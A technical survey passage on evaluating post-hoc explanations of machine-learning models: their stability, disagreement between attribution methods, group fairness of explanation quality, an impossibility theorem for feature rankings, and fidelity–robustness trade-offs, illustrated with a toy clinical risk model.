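Suppose the toy model classifies a risk of 0.5 or more as "high". If an explanation marks only x1, the risk is 0.6 and adding other tests never makes it low, so the explanation is hard-stable and its rate is 1. If it marks only x3, the risk is 0.3, which is low. With r = 1, we can add nothing, x1 or x2. Adding either test changes the prediction to "high", so only one of the three options keeps it low and the rate is 1/3.

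For images, there are too many combinations to check. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and mark 49 of them, which leaves about a quadrillion ways to add up to ten. They estimate the rate from N random additions instead. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the share of additions that change the prediction to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes 738 model evaluations, however many features the image has. If 59 sampled additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it is weaker than their definition, which allows no exceptions.

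The earlier approach gave a true worst-case guarantee, but for a modified model that averaged the original's predictions over many copies of the input with randomly hidden features. If each copy kept a quarter of the features, the guarantee covered at most two added features, and accuracy fell considerably. The new method works on the original model. Jin and colleagues also found that milder averaging, which keeps at least half of the features, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

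One study compared four attribution methods and a random control on 2,000 photographs and 10,653 short texts. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates on photographs, and every method beat the control. On text, the methods were hard to tell apart.

These results seem to reverse those of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found LIME and other methods that work by altering the input less stable than gradient-based ones, because the two tests measure different things. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered the input and computed a new explanation, whereas Jin and colleagues kept the explanation and gave the model more of the same input. The second test is closer to coverage than to robustness in the usual sense. It also has its own trivial solution, since an explanation that marks every feature leaves nothing to add and is always hard-stable. Jin and colleagues avoid this by marking 25% of the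 features every time.

### When methods disagree

A user can also get a different explanation by switching methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

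The researchers turned these judgements into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists. If x1 wins each tie, the toy patient's top two features are x1 and x2 under Shapley's rule, and x3 and x1 under one-at-a-time removal. Feature agreement is 1/2, but rank agreement is 0 because x1 is first in one list and second in the other.

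They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network that used seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely in how they ranked regions (a correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement in how they ranked pixels (0.001).

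In an online study, participants were asked how they settle disagreements between explanations. In 86% of responses, they described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no answer. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when explanations disagreed, but this is weak evidence in its favour because it ranked near the bottom on most of the fidelity metrics for images in the LATEC comparison.

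Sarpong and Commey expect much of this disagreement because the methods often differ in their baselines or in how they define absence. Krishna's results partly support them. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how steeply the output responds to a feature, and the second also takes the feature's value into account.

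Before treating a disagreement as real, Sarpong and Commey would check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare their baselines and how they define a feature's absence, and measure each method's sampling error against a longer run. These checks would prevent many false alarms, but a doctor would still need a way to choose between two correctly computed explanations.

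### Agreement as a condition of trust

*How can we trust opaque systems?* takes the stricter view that an explanation can be trusted only if methods with the same goal agree on it. The reasoning comes from the philosophy of science. If several methods prone to different errors give the same result, that result is unlikely to be due to an error in any one of them.

Methods can agree for the wrong reasons. For example, two heatmap methods might both trace the outlines in a picture, whatever the model does. To guard against this, the paper adds two requirements. The methods must give different explanations for clearly different cases, and each method on its own must give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. How similar the explanations must be depends on the context.

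These additions would catch the outline-tracing methods, but not errors that vary with the input. LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on switching features off. If the model reacts strangely to greyed-out patches, both methods may make the same error on a given photograph, and that error may change from one photograph to the next. Their correlation of 0.90 is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

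The condition also depends on what "with the same goal" means. If Shapley's rule and one-at-a-time removal share a goal, then under the condition nobody should trust either explanation of the toy patient, although both are correct. If their goals differ, the condition applies only to methods that measure nearly the same thing, and such methods tend to share their errors.

The paper is purely conceptual and does not establish how often explanations that pass its tests are correct. Explanations that fail the tests can also be correct. In the hand-built networks of Lee and colleagues, a user who required explanations to agree would have rejected the correct explanation from Integrated Gradients for the "or" rule, along with the bad one from Kernel SHAP.

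## Are explanations equally good for every group of people?

A hospital's model may misdiagnose a man and a woman because it relies on something irrelevant, such as their postcodes. The man's doctor will probably ignore the prediction if the explanation shows the postcode, but the woman's doctor may trust hers if the explanation wrongly lists fever and heart rate. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar case to show how a model that is equally wrong for both sexes can still lead to worse care for one of them.

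Explanation fairness concerns the quality of the explanations. Auditors also use explanations for a different purpose, to find out whether a model discriminates, for example by marking down women who apply for a job. A discriminating model can have accurate explanations for everyone, and a fair model can have poor ones. (A theorem discussed below limits what audits for discrimination can establish.)

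The two questions meet when an auditor judges a model by a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that

gap shown by the surrogate = gap in the model + (surrogate's mean error for group 1 − its mean error for group 2)

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a surrogate model used to explain it approves 60% of men and 50% of women. The surrogate matches the model's approval rate for men but overstates the rate for women by 10 percentage points. An auditor who relies on it would see a gap of 10 points when the real gap is 20.

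### An average that describes nobody

The toy risk model, f = 0.1 + 0.5·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3, shows how an average can hide a difference between groups. Every patient below has the separate risk factor x3. Patients in group A tested positive on both tests, x1 and x2. Patients in group B tested positive on the first test, but their clinic doesn't offer the second, and the software records the missing result as 0.

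| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values | (0.25, 0.25, 0.2) | (0.5, 0, 0.2) |
| Top feature | x1 (tied with x2) | x1 |
| Fall in risk when x1 is removed | 0 | 0.5 |

If the groups are the same size, the average fall is 0.25, although no patient has a fall of that size. If only one patient in ten belongs to group A, the average is 0.45, and the explanations look good even though the top feature makes no difference for anyone in group A.

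Balagopalan and colleagues measure such differences in two ways. If F is the average fidelity over everyone and Fⱼ is the average for group j, then

worst-group gap = the largest value of F − Fⱼ

between-group gap = the average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups

The toy example has a worst-group gap of 0.25 and a between-group gap of 0.5 when the groups are equal in size. The worst-group gap is the amount by which the published average overstates explanation quality for the worst-served group. It shrinks as that group's share of the data grows, because the average moves closer to the group's own score.

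The explanations account for only part of the 0.5 gap. The largest fall from removing any single feature is 0.2 in group A (x3) and 0.5 in group B, so a gap of 0.3 would remain even if each explanation named the best feature. The gap also depends on the metric. Keeping only x1 gives a risk of 0.6 in both groups, so a sufficiency test shows no gap.

### The two studies from 2022

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four kinds of surrogate on four tabular datasets. LIME and SHAP explained single predictions, while a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (a sum of one curve per feature) imitated the whole model. Fidelity meant agreement between the surrogate's output and the model's. The researchers measured it by accuracy, the share of cases in which both gave the same yes/no answer, and by AUROC, which scores how well the surrogate ranks the model's "yes" cases above its "no"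 cases. These are the gaps for LIME when it explained a neural network, in percentage points:

| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Worst-group gap (accuracy) | Between-group gap (accuracy) | Between-group gap (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | 2 sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| LSAC: passing the bar exam | 5 racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| MIMIC: death in intensive care | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
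| Recidivism: reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

In their summary, Balagopalan and colleagues report gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 7% refers to AUROC. Measured by accuracy, the gap between men and women on the Adult dataset was almost three times as large. Men were probably the worse-served group there. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. That share works out to a third here, and women make up about a third of the dataset. Balagopalan and colleagues also note that the group with the worst explanations is not always the minority.

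SHAP had no gap on any dataset when it used all the features. This is weak evidence of its quality, because SHAP's attributions and the baseline always add up to the model's output, so SHAP will pass any test that compares only the outputs. It would pass in the toy example too, since the Shapley values and the baseline risk of 0.1 add up to 0.8 in both groups. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to a subset of the features, as developers often do to keep explanations short.

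They suspected that the surrogates were picking up group membership indirectly from other features, which predicted sex or race well. On MIMIC they kept only ten features that carried almost no information about a patient's sex, and the accuracy gaps fell to 0.6 points or less. AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for decision trees, though the model now predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes AUROC sensitive to a few cases. Training the model itself to be fairer had mixed results. On LSAC the decision tree's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

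The researchers tried to repair LIME by fitting its formula once, giving more weight to the examples it got wrong, and fitting it again. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on Recidivism. For decision trees, they balanced the groups in the training data, which didn't help consistently and made one gap larger.

A simulation of law-school admissions suggested that fidelity gaps could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. This estimate depends on the assumption that poor explanations lead to worse decisions, and the size of that effect came from experiments on another task. Balagopalan and colleagues call for studies with real users.

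Dai and colleagues studied the same problem at the same time but tested more criteria. They compared six attribution methods on datasets about credit, school performance and criminal defendants, using a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset. The criteria were fidelity, stability under small changes to the input, consistency between repeated runs, and sparsity (how few features have a sizeable attribution). Groups differed significantly in 18.5% of the 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and metric. They differed significantly on at least one metric in 56% of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and method.

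| Method | Share of tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 33.3% |
| SHAP | 29.6% |
| Plain gradients | 22.2% |
| LIME | 11.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% |
| MAPLE (fits a local linear model, as LIME does) | 3.7% |

SHAP does badly in this study and perfectly in the other because the two studies test fidelity differently. Dai and colleagues added noise to the features outside an explanation's top five and recorded how much the prediction changed, and SHAP can fail this test. Of the 11 significant differences on this test, 7 involved neural networks, which also generally had wider gaps.

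These percentages are rough. Each test compared only five pairs of group averages, from five random splits of the same data, so it could easily have missed real differences. Dai and colleagues found 30 significant differences in 162 tests, but chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% level if no real differences existed. They also point out that unequal sparsity may be accurate, because a model can rely on more features for one group than for another.

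### Few replications, and one close look at medicine

Few studies have followed. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of these disparities by generating artificial data and changing one property at a time. The gaps in LIME's fidelity between groups grew when the training data covered only part of one group's range, when a feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the model lacked a relevant feature. The effects were larger for neural networks than for linear models. Experiments on the Adult dataset also supported the last two causes.

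Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues knew of only these three studies of the problem, all on tabular data, when they wrote *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025). They extended the work to five language models, using six attribution methods and seven metrics of fidelity, robustness and complexity. Explanations for male and female inputs differed significantly in 72.4% of 5,040 runs, and by a considerable amount in 54.8%.

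Much of that total comes from an unusual task, in which the model classifies sentences such as "She takes her to a hospital" as being about a man or a woman. The gaps persisted when the researchers trained models from scratch on balanced sentence pairs, and they conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute. But a classifier could also produce gaps by learning to detect female words and answering "male" whenever it finds none. Removing "she" would then change its answer while removing "he" would not, so even a perfect explanation would score differently for the two sexes. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the fidelity gap for a given model often had the same direction whichever explanation method they used. The result for criminal defendants is more relevant to practice, because sex is only one of several features in that task. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency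 still differed significantly in 63% of those runs.

The most careful test so far in medical imaging, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), compares women with dense and less dense breasts. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a cancer. The study used 1,345 images of cancers that radiologists had outlined. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of less dense breasts.

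About half of that gap came from the kinds of cancer in each group. Clusters of tiny calcium specks, which all the maps located less well than solid lumps, were more common in dense breasts. After adjusting for this and other differences between the cases, Jaheen found 7.6 fewer hits per 100 cancers in dense breasts, a gap that was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The unadjusted gap shows how much worse the maps are for women with dense breasts, whatever the reason, while the adjusted gap helps developers work out whether density itself is the cause.

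The classifiers also relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. When Jaheen filled in the cancer with surrounding tissue, the classifiers' scores fell less for women with dense breasts than for other women. A faithful map should therefore point to the cancer less often in dense breasts. A direct test of fidelity, which removed the hottest pixels first and then the coolest, found no significant difference in fidelity between the two groups after adjustment. The maps may be correctly showing that the classifier is less trustworthy for women with dense breasts.

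### Equal quality or equal content?

Some researchers want explanations to have the same content for different groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, define explanation fairness in this way:

P(explanation | relevant features, group a) = P(explanation | same relevant features, group b)

In Popoola and Sheppard's example, a bank approves two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but the explanations show that debt counted more heavily against one of them. The explanations are unfair under this definition. But if the model does treat the applicants' debt differently, the explanations are accurate, and giving both applicants the same one would hide the discrimination. When explanations are faithful, comparing their content across groups therefore tests whether the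 model treats those groups equally. Popoola and Sheppard themselves say that similar attributions do not ensure that all groups can understand and act on their explanations equally well.

Comparing average heatmaps shows even less about quality. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) studied a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They averaged the heatmaps within each of five ethnic groups and scored how similar the averages were on a scale from 0 to 1. With one heatmap method, every group scored between 0.89 and 0.92, although the share of diseased eyes that the model detected ranged from 54% to 77%.

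If the heatmaps within one group were shuffled so that each patient got someone else's, the group's average map and the similarity score would not change, but the explanations would be worthless. Averaging also removes much of the detail. Individual maps had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 with their own group's average. The score also leaves out patients whose disease the model missed, because Djoumessi and Berens used only correctly classified images.

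Explanations can also differ between groups without being worse for either. In the toy example, the Shapley values for groups A and B differ but both sets are correct, so forcing them to match would make at least one set wrong.

### How many patients a fair test needs

Group labels can be incomplete even where a dataset has them. Djoumessi and Berens had to leave 14,660 of their 90,595 images out of the comparison, because the patient's ethnicity was missing or the group was too small. Small groups are a problem even with perfect records, because the average of a small sample is imprecise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

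n = 16σ² / δ²

people in each of two equal groups, where σ is the standard deviation of the score. For a yes/no score near 50%, such as whether a heatmap hits the cancer, σ² is about 0.25. Detecting a gap of 14 points then takes about 200 patients per group, and a gap of 5 points takes 1,600. If one group makes up only 5% of patients and the tester samples them as they arrive, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 17,000 patients in total, 840 of them from the smaller group.

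Dividing the data further makes the estimates much less certain. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, measured how much of each Grad-CAM map lay inside the lungs, using 500 X-rays from each sex. The share was 3.9 percentage points higher for men, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.4. Among false alarms, where a misleading map could do harm, there were only 55 men and 73 women. The difference there was 6.9 points, but the interval ran from −1.6 to 15.3, so the maps could have been slightly better for women or much better for men. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test combinations such as Black women because the samples were too small.

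When many groups are compared, chance alone can also make explanations look unfair. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compared explanations of hate-speech predictions across eight target groups, such as women and refugees. It scored plausibility by how well the words each explanation highlighted matched those people had marked, then took the difference between the best and worst groups. Training the language model RoBERTa on the marked words while discouraging it from encoding the target group reduced this difference from 0.06 to 0.03.

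A gap of 0 is not a realistic target for such a measure, because group averages differ by chance. Scores in that study had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so if eight groups of 1,000 posts each had equally good explanations, the best and worst averages would still differ by about 0.03. Most groups in the study were probably larger, so chance may not explain the whole remaining gap, but a tester who reports only the largest difference can't tell. Shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing the gap each time would show how large a difference to expect from chance.

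## Can one explanation satisfy every criterion at once?

An explanation can meet every criterion if the model is simple enough. For example, the model f = 0.1 + 0.5·x1 + 0.2·x3 only adds up its features. For a patient with both features, attributing 0.5 to x1 and 0.2 to x3 accounts for the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline risk, and correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature or both. The two features together reproduce the full output. The attributions change only when the prediction does, and they are as accurate for women as for men.

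The definitions of the criteria are therefore compatible, but conflicts arise when several features carry the same information or when a small change in the input greatly changes the model's behaviour.

### Why no ranking can suit every retrained model

In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), the independent researchers Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads prove a theorem about features that carry the same information. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values across many people. The authors write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, and define three properties:

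- A ranking is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with additive completeness or coverage.

The theorem assumes that training can produce two models, f and f′, that order some pair of features differently, so that φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) but φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). Suppose that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, this order is the same for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ has to place k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking instead placed k above j for both models, it would be unfaithful to f.

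The toy risk model shows how this can happen. If its two tests always agree in the data, retraining can produce the model described earlier that uses only the first test (model A). It can just as easily produce one that uses only the second, f = 0.1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.2·x3 (model B), and no measure of accuracy on those data can favour either. Suppose that half the patients have each feature, and that SHAP fills in absent features independently of the others:

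| Average size of SHAP values | x1 | x2 | x3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | x1, x3, x2 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | x2, x3, x1 |
| Average of the two | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.10 | x1 and x2 tied, then x3 |

The paper describes its proof as deliberately simple, and an appendix acknowledges that demanding one fixed ranking for models that disagree makes the task "trivially impossible". The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often retrained models disagree.

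### How often retraining reverses the order

If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them in any model gives another model with the same expected error but the opposite ranking of the two. When the training procedure also treats them alike, both rankings are equally likely.

Correlation alone doesn't make features interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models, which combine many small decision trees, on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance changed at a rate of 48%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a rate of 2%, because one feature clearly mattered more. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable order.

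What matters is the size of the average gap between two features, Δ, relative to how much that gap varies between retrained models, σ. If the variation follows a normal curve, then

chance that a model reverses the average order = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. A gap of one standard deviation gives a 16% chance of reversal. In tests on 1,325 correlated pairs, the formula was accurate when the gap was at least half a standard deviation. For smaller gaps it predicted reversals in 40% of cases, but only 18% occurred.

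The researchers surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each and compared every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one pair, each of the two possible orders appeared in at least 3 of the 20 models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Datasets with more features have more pairs, so they have more chances to include an unstable one.

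The introduction describes the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. The survey doesn't establish that, because it counted reversals between any two correlated features, including unimportant ones.

The paper also gives two figures for the survey's statistical power, each correct for a different case. A sample of 20 models has a 32% chance of revealing a pair as unstable if the pair's less common order occurs in 10% of all possible models, and about a 60% chance if it occurs in 15%. The paper concludes that 68% is a conservative lower bound.

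But the survey can also overcount. A pair whose less common order occurs in only 5% of models still has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. A dataset with 50 such pairs that varied independently would have a 98% chance of being wrongly labelled unstable. The survey shows that reversals are common in benchmark data, but it gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

### Averaging over models, and what it costs

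Caraker and colleagues divide the achievable methods into two families. Methods that explain a single model can be faithful and complete, but retraining the model may reverse their rankings. The second family averages over many models, which can make the ranking stable but requires reporting ties between interchangeable features. The classification covers only methods that return a definite ranking, so it excludes a report that x1 ranked above x2 in 12 of 20 models, which may be more informative than the output of either family.

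The remedy they propose, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), averages the importance scores of independently trained models. The last row of the table above is a small example. The average over M models varies less than a single model's score, because its variance is σ²/M. To keep the chance of reversing a real gap below 5%, a developer needs about

M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²

models. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced reversals between correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%.

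For the two measurements of cell size, averaging 25 models reduced the rate only from 45% to 30%. The paper reports no reversals with averages of 50 models, but only 50 models were trained, so every average of 50 would have used the same ones. The paper's formula suggests that this pair needs about 120.

The averages of real models are almost never exactly equal, so somebody has to decide what counts as a tie. Caraker and colleagues call two features tied if the gap between their averages is less than 1.96 times its standard error. Such a tie means only that the models trained so far can't separate the features, and training more models may break it.

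Averaging can misrank a model's features as well as produce ties. The average in the table ranks x2 above x3, although x2 has no effect on model A. A hospital that used model A and published the average would tell its doctors that the second test matters more than the separate risk factor, which is false for that model. This example contradicts the paper's claim that averaging stays faithful when it compares features from different correlated groups.

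The same problem affects explanations of individual decisions. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 6,602 applicants were rejected, and for 43% of them the main reason would depend on which of 25 retrained models it came from. Taking the reason from the average across the models would make it consistent, but it could then be a feature that the model that rejected the applicant ignored.

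Another possible remedy is to fill in absent features with values that are likely given the known ones. In the example above, the first test reveals the result of the second, so this version of SHAP gives each test 0.125 in both models. It produces the same tie as averaging and requires no retraining, but it also assigns importance to a test that model A ignores.

Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies to this version when two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles, as long as some model gives them unequal scores. In the example, no model does, because the tests always agree. The paper's experiments don't establish how much the method helps in practice, because they used software that only approximates it.

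### Audits for proxy discrimination

A lender may not be allowed to use an applicant's race, but postcodes can stand in for it. An auditor might therefore check whether the lender's model ranks postcode above a legitimate feature such as income. Caraker and colleagues prove that if the two features are correlated and about equally important on average, an audit of one trained model will flag postcode about half the time. Two auditors who examine separately trained models will therefore disagree half the time. With three protected attributes, each with its own unstable proxy, the chance of getting all three right is 1/8 if the errors are independent.

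The randomness arises when the lender trains the model. Two auditors who compute exact SHAP values for the same model, using the same reference data, will agree, and their ranking may correctly show which feature that model uses more. The paper's claim that the conclusion depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the feature is too strong, because the seed affects the conclusion by changing what the model relies on.

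The theorem shows that a ranking is a poor test of whether the outcomes are discriminatory. Suppose model A uses postcode, model B uses income, and the two always agree on whom to approve. The audit flags A and clears B, although both reject the same people. Comparing approval rates between racial groups would give the same result for both models. A rule that bans postcodes as an input would still prohibit A but allow B, so to enforce it the auditor needs to know which feature the deployed model uses.

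### What the computer-checked proof covers

The theory was checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Lean version contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. The central theorem uses none of the axioms about how models behave and assumes only that two models order a pair of features differently.

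Other results rest on much more:

| Result | Axioms it needs |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | None |
| Boosted trees satisfy the theorem's assumption | 4 |
| How unequally boosted trees treat two equivalent features | 9 |
| Convergence of DASH, and the minimum number of models needed to certify stability | Up to 16 |

Lean confirms that these results follow from the axioms, but it can't check whether the axioms describe real models. Under one axiom, a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. In the breast cancer models, the ratio of importance to splits varied by about 35% for the simplest trees and 66% for deep ones.

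The paper's formula for unequal treatment is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that trees split on the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as on its equivalent, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms that informal checking had missed. Contradictory axioms can be used to prove anything, so this was a serious error, and it was corrected.

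### From overall rankings to one patient

The main theorem concerns overall rankings and changes caused by retraining. It doesn't limit how stable an explanation can be when the input changes slightly, or when SHAP draws a new random sample. It also doesn't show that fidelity conflicts with additive completeness, since SHAP's attributions add up correctly for both model A and model B.

The same proof works for a single patient if two models order that patient's features differently. Caraker and colleagues also argue that individual rankings are, on average, at least as unstable as overall ones. They assume that averaging over patients reduces the noise but leaves the gap between the features unchanged.

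That assumption can fail. Suppose x1 matters much more than x2 for half the patients and much less for the other half. The two would be nearly tied in the overall ranking, so their order could keep changing with retraining even if each patient's own ranking stayed the same. A developer should therefore test the stability of individual explanations directly.

### Fidelity against robustness in a fixed model

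A different conflict can arise without any retraining. If small changes in the input strongly affect the model's output, a faithful explanation may have to change too, so making the explanation steadier could make it less accurate.

Yeh and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their reply is that a moderate amount of smoothing, the averaging over nearby inputs described earlier, can improve both properties. They prove that

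infidelity of the smoothed explanation ≤ [C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)] × average infidelity of the original explanations nearby

C₁ is small if the model's behaviour varies much less between nearby inputs than the explanations do. C₂ is small if the errors of nearby explanations point in different directions and cancel out. With C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.83, so the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at least 17% below the local average. The bound is useful only if C₁ is below 1/4, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

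The theorem compares the smoothed explanation with the average of its neighbours, so it doesn't establish whether the smoothed explanation is better than the original at that exact point. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real tension is between fidelity at one input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity are "not strictly opposed".

A function with a small ripple shows this tension. Let f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(100x). The ripple barely affects the output, but it makes the gradient swing between 0 and 2. At x = 0 the gradient is 2, while the average gradient over several ripples is 1:

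| Increase in x | Actual rise in f | Rise predicted by the gradient | Rise predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The ordinary gradient accurately describes the effect of tiny changes in x, while the smoothed gradient is accurate for larger ones. The smoothed gradient is also far more robust. When x moves from 0 to 0.031, the smoothed gradient stays at 1, but the ordinary gradient drops from 2 to almost 0. For a doctor who wants to know what a realistic change in blood pressure would do, smoothing improves both fidelity and robustness. But a developer looking for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with tiny changes needs the ordinary gradient.

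The experiments of Yeh and colleagues support their reply but also contain a trade-off. These are some of their results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where low scores are better on both measures:

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.23 |
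| Explanation optimized for low infidelity | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing made the explanations about twice as robust without making them less faithful. But the most faithful method was also the least robust. It had an advantage on infidelity because the researchers had optimized it for the same test, which removes square patches of the image. On handwritten digits, the same method had the best scores on both measures, so the trade-off isn't universal.

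A small user study suggests that the fidelity gained by smoothing may not help people much. Sixteen participants tried to tell whether a model had used a picture or its caption. The smoothed gradient had lower infidelity than the ordinary gradient (0.38 against 0.55), but participants were right 50% of the time with one and 47% with the other, about the same as guessing. With an explanation optimized for low infidelity, they were right 88% of the time.

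The choice of fidelity metric also affects whether a trade-off appears, as the reversals that Shanklin and colleagues proved would suggest. In the original toy model, the Shapley explanation was more robust than the one-at-a-time removal explanation. It also scored better on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, so there is a trade-off only when fidelity is measured by comprehensiveness.

Robustness tests can also mislead. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Robustness* that a test can penalize an explanation method for a weakness in the network if the test ignores changes in the model's output. They propose a new definition of similar inputs, a new robustness metric, and a generative network that produces suitable test inputs.

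*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, is more optimistic. It argues that looking for robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, though it acknowledges that the result could depend on how fidelity is measured. Testing for robustness can help rule out explanations that are mostly noise, but an explanation that never changes would also pass.

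### Does a more robust model have more faithful explanations?

Developers can change the model instead of smoothing the explanation. Explanation-guided learning trains a model using information about which parts of the input it should rely on. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this makes models more robust and their explanations more faithful. Robustness here means the model stays accurate when a misleading clue no longer predicts the right answer, which is different from the robustness of an explanation.

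They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three clues to the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the clue matched the clothing in 95% of the training images. They then tested the models on images with randomly assigned clues, where a model that had learned to rely on the clue would often be wrong.

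One approach also trained the model on images that showed only the clothing, which improved accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, averaged over the test settings. Other approaches penalized the model when its heatmap highlighted anything outside the clothing, or rewarded heatmaps that matched the clothing's outline. These penalties and rewards improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, but increased the share of the attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. They made the heatmaps much more plausible but the model only slightly more robust.

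Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity with a perturbation test that replaces parts of the image in order of their attributed importance. When the background was the clue and matched 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made one network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP.

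The coloured square produced a similar result. Combining the approaches made the network more accurate on images with random clues, more reliant on the clothing, and more likely to have heatmaps that highlighted the clothing. But fidelity fell across the explanation methods. The researchers suggest that training shifted the heatmaps towards the clothing more than it shifted the model's behaviour. The original heatmaps could score well on fidelity because they correctly highlighted the square that the flawed model was using.

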